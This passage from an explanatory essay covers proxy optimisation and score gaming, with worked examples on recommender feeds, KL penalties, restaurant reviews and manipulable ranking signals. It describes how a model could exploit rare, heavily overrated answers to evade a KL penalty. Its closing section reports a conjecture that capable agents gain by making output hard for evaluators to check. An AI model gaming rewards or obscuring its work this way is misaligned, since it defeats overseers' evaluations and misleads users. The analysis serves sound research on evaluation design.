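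Their example is a recommender with four qualities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The feed's value is the sum of all four, and because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and quality of engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Feed | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
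|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After more optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed starts with very little revenue or good engagement. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy but lowers the total by 1.86.

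Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, the losses can become arbitrarily large. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical discussion of their model, Neth points out that this can happen only if an omitted quality can fall far enough. If the feed had started with 1 on every quality, for a total of 4, maximising the proxy would have been a large improvement. The conditions also exclude any measure of value with a lowest possible level, although proxies can plainly do harm under such measures too.

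Neth proposes a different condition under which maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition is that some quality the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. That seems plausible for many feeds and search engines, but the result includes no estimate of how long this would take.

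Evaluators can struggle to keep up as systems become more complicated. Wang and Huang consider an agent that uses several tools, where evaluators need to check each tool and each pair of tools whose outputs have to fit together. If all pairs matter, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who add five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of what is needed for 10 tools, but 10 percent for 100. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since many pairs never interact and a check on one quality often improves another.

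### Weak incentives for unmeasured work

When part of a job can't be measured, it may be better to reward the measured part less. Wang and Huang credit two economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, with proving in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones. A strong reward for one task takes effort away from the others, which is the classic argument for weak incentives.

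Suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between headlines, which her employer judges by clicks, and fact-checking, which nobody measures. Both matter equally, and the value of each task is the square root of the hours she spends on it. In a simple version of Wang and Huang's model, λ is how much she works for the score instead of the goal. She gives headlines a weight of 1 and fact-checking a weight of 1 − λ, and divides her hours in proportion to the squares of these weights.

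| λ | Hours on headlines | Hours on checking | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

A weak incentive does almost no damage here, but a strong one nearly eliminates fact-checking. The main drawback of a weak incentive, which the example leaves out, is that she might work fewer than ten hours. Weak incentives also work badly for someone who cares only about the score, because that person has no reason to check facts however small the reward for clicks.

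### Holding the optimiser back

A proxy can be badly wrong about extreme cases without harm if the optimiser never reaches them. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of ten items was almost as good as it would have been with normal errors. The proxy failed when a ranker picked the highest-scoring of a million. The ranker could instead pick at random from the items that score well.

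The next table uses the same two kinds of error as that example and shows the expected G of the chosen item.

| Choice | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random item from the top 10 percent | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random item from the top 0.1 percent | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Highest-scoring of a million items | 3.44 | 0.06 |

Choosing at random from the top 10 percent protects well against heavy-tailed errors, but if the errors are normal, it loses almost two thirds of the quality the ranker could have had. The ranker also has to set the cut-off without knowing how the errors are distributed. The result of Kwa and colleagues implies that if the cut-off is too high, choosing at random won't protect against heavy tails.

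Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty described earlier, which can also fail under heavy-tailed error. For example, suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A model can raise its average proxy reward by at least 10 by giving answers with errors above 100 a tenth of the time, which produces a KL divergence of about 1.06. It can gain at least as much by giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, which produces a divergence of only about 0.0003. With normally distributed errors, the same two changes would produce divergences of about 500 and 5 million.

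The penalty depends on how much the model changes its behaviour on average, so a change that affects one answer in 100,000 barely increases it. Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily lead the model to exploit this, and that the model can't do so if the proxy has an upper limit. A limit is easy to impose, but it also stops the proxy from distinguishing a very good answer from an excellent one.

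Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, under which the system may not change the qualities its objective omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. In their recommender example, however, the constraint would have kept the feed at its starting value of 16, because neither revenue nor engagement quality could rise without lowering something else. The constraint also requires the system to hold constant qualities that nobody can measure.

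All of these limits apply to an optimiser that its owner controls. A search engine can restrain its own training, but it can't make a publisher's document agent stop after a few edits. If the search engine chooses at random from the top 10 percent of documents, publishers will compete to get into that group.

### When a better score takes a better product

Effort spent on raising a score can also improve the quality the score is meant to measure. A restaurant that wants to rise on a review site can buy reviews, but it can also cook better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make real improvement more attractive than gaming the score.

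Suppose the site can observe a restaurant's reviews and how many people check in there. The rates below come from an example of a student who can either study or cheat.

| One hour spent on | Adds to reviews | Adds to check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Better cooking | 2 | 2 |
| Buying reviews | 3 | 0 |
| Paying people to check in | 0 | 3 |

If the site ranks by reviews alone or by check-ins alone, the best use of an hour is buying whichever one it counts. But if it weights the two equally, an hour of cooking adds 4 points and an hour of cheating adds 3, so better cooking is the best use of the hour even though it isn't the most efficient way to raise either measure.

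In general, a scoring rule can induce the honest activity exactly when no mix of other activities does at least as well on every measure with less effort. To match an hour of cooking on both measures, a cheat needs 2/3 of an hour for reviews and 2/3 for check-ins, a total of 4/3 hours, which is more effort than cooking. If any rule that never penalises a higher measure can induce the honest activity, a weighted sum of the measures can too.

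Suppose that AI tools raise the output of an hour of cheating from 3 to 5. Matching the cook by cheating now takes 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, so no such rule will make the restaurant cook. The site would have to find a measure that is harder to fake, or make faking take longer again.

A platform could also make use of the fact that improvements last. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) cites a result by Harris and co-authors that repeated scoring can induce more kinds of desirable behaviour if real improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming doesn't. If an hour of cooking practice helps a restaurant for two months, a restaurant that buys reviews instead has to spend 0.8 hours each month to keep up, or 1.6 hours in total. This works only if bought reviews stop counting after a month, and discarding old reviews also erases part of honest restaurants'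 records.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports from earlier work that when competitors, such as restaurants, differ in how efficiently they turn effort into scores, a more complicated formula can sometimes succeed where every weighted sum fails. Raising the standard isn't a substitute for a better formula. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people near a pass mark choose manipulation, which is easier but might not work, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. Moving the mark changes who is near it, but the overall pattern depends on the relative difficulty and effectiveness of the two options. Making improvement easier, for example by telling sellers what buyers complained about, may therefore do more good than a stricter cut-off.

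To use these results, a site has to know roughly how effort turns into scores. The weights that reward good cooking may differ from those that best predict a good meal today, so the site may have to accept a less accurate ranking to get better restaurants. No formula can reward a quality that affects nothing the site observes.

### Revising the proxy

Companies do correct their proxies. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, but the old measures had already had time to do damage.

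In theory, a designer can avoid the failure by regularly revising the proxy. In the example of the feed whose four qualities started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the designer first tells the recommender to maximise revenue plus diversity while keeping the other two qualities fixed. This brings revenue and diversity to 5 each. The designer then does the same with engagement quality and well-being, and the feed reaches the best possible total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure reaches the best state if each new proxy combines the quality that currently matters most with the one that matters least.

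Neth objects that a designer who could measure all of these qualities and their importance would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. The designer then needs to know only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to tell. The Bing bug looked like a success in the short run, and a decline may have causes unrelated to the ranker.

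### Giving less weight to data people can manipulate

A ranker that keeps correcting itself can still settle on the wrong rule. Suppose it estimates each page's quality as w × M, where w is the weight it gives to the signal M. Publishers put more effort into gaming when the weight is higher, so

M = G + w × gaming skill

If G and gaming skill are independent, with averages of 0 and variances of 1, the ranker's average squared error is

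(1 − w)² + w⁴

The (1 − w)² part comes from using too little of the information about quality, and the w⁴ part from gaming.

A naive ranker sets the weight w at 1, because M measured quality perfectly before anyone gamed it. Once publishers respond, the new data justify a weight of only 0.5. At 0.5 publishers game less, so the next data justify 0.8. At 0.8 they game more, and the justified weight falls to 0.61. If the ranker keeps updating, the weight settles at 0.68.

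| Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the signal) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Frankel and Kartik prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the ranker does best by committing to a lower weight than it would otherwise settle on, in this case 0.59 instead of 0.68. The 0.68 weight fits the data exactly, so a slightly lower one fits almost as well and already reduces gaming.

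The ranker has to keep the weight at 0.59 to get this benefit. At that weight, publishers game the proxy so little that the data would justify a weight of 0.74. An engineer who looked only at recent accuracy would want to raise the weight, but doing so would bring the gaming back.

The remedy also suits a dominant platform better than one of many competitors. If a small search engine gives a signal less weight while its rivals don't, publishers will keep gaming the signal to rank well on the rivals, so the small engine will lose accuracy without reducing the gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that competitive markets might need government intervention to reach the better weight. Their model also assumes that manipulation never improves pages. If some of it does, a lower weight discourages those improvements too.

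### Hiding or randomising the rule

Keeping a scoring rule secret makes it harder to optimise for, but Kleinberg and Raghavan give two reasons to doubt this defence. People can infer much of the rule from the decisions it produces, as document agents did when they learned from rankings alone. Secrecy also creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and outsiders who don't.

Keeping the ranking method secret may reduce the total amount of gaming but widen the gap between skilled and unskilled players. An agency with five hundred clients can compare their rankings and work out what a search engine rewards, while a shop owner with one website can only guess. This unfairness can also make the ranking less accurate, because differences in gaming skill put pages in the wrong order. Secrecy also makes it harder for the shop owner to find out why she lost her place, or to challenge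 a mistake.

Choosing the ranking rule at random can deter faking even if the ranker announces that it will do so. Suppose a high rank is worth $100 to a seller and she can fake either of two signals for $60 each. If she knows which signal the ranker uses, she makes $40 by faking it. If the ranker announces that it will choose between them by coin toss, faking one signal brings in $50 on average and faking both brings in $100 at a cost of $120, so she loses money either way. Randomising doesn't deter her if faking is cheap. At $10 per signal, she would fake both and make $80.

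Randomisation is unfair in its own way, because two equally good sellers can get different results by chance. A seller who is strong on only one signal, without gaming it, will lose half the time for reasons unrelated to her goods. Users also get worse results whenever the less informative signal is selected. Still, randomisation may be fairer than secrecy, because the shop owner and the agency face the same odds.

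### A conjecture about more capable agents

These remedies assume that the evaluation keeps working while agents try to do well on it. Wang and Huang conjecture that this assumption fails once agents are capable enough. Below some level of capability, an agent does best by putting all its effort into the work itself, although it gives too little to the qualities that the evaluation misses. As capability rises past that level, further effort on the work brings diminishing returns, and the agent gains more by spending some of its effort on making its output hard to assess accurately. A document agent might do this without tampering with the evaluator's code, for example by writing pages with so many interlocking claims and sources that an automatic checker misses most of the errors.

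If they are right, making an agent more capable could leave its users worse off for a while, and adding measures might not help, because the agent could undermine measures faster than evaluators add them.

Wang and Huang present this as a conjecture. They acknowledge that they have to assume evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, and that they haven't shown in general that there is a single point at which agents start to benefit from undermining the evaluation. The assumption may not hold, because evaluators can also use more capable AI. They can also refuse to give credit for work they can't check, which would remove much of the reward for being obscure but would penalise honest work that is difficult to follow.

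### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

Philosophers disagree about why it is bad to pursue a proxy. C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases in which simple metrics replace someone's richer values. His objection, as Neth summarises it, is that the metric distorts what the person cares about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but finds this explanation incomplete. Every proxy leaves something out, and people often have good reason to use one anyway, because they can't measure what they want. On Neth's account, value capture is often bad because maximising the proxy eventually produces worse outcomes by the person's own standards.

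The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a woman starts a blog because she loves explaining chemistry, and after a few years cares only about her number of subscribers. Her subscribers happen to want exactly the explanations she used to enjoy writing, so the blog is as good as ever. If pursuing a proxy is bad only because of its results, nothing has gone wrong, but if the distortion of her values is bad in itself, she has still lost something.

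The argument from outcomes is enough for a search engine, because a ranker has no richer values to lose. The other complaint concerns the people being ranked, such as a researcher who begins to choose her questions by how many citations they will bring. A better proxy would improve her work, but she might still be working to raise her score.

Decision theory is usually taken to recommend maximising some measure of value. A measure that includes everything that matters is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use will probably fail under enough optimisation. Neth concludes more broadly that procedures which maximise a fixed metric, including some forms of cost-benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run. People can still use a metric in moderation and give it up when it stops working.
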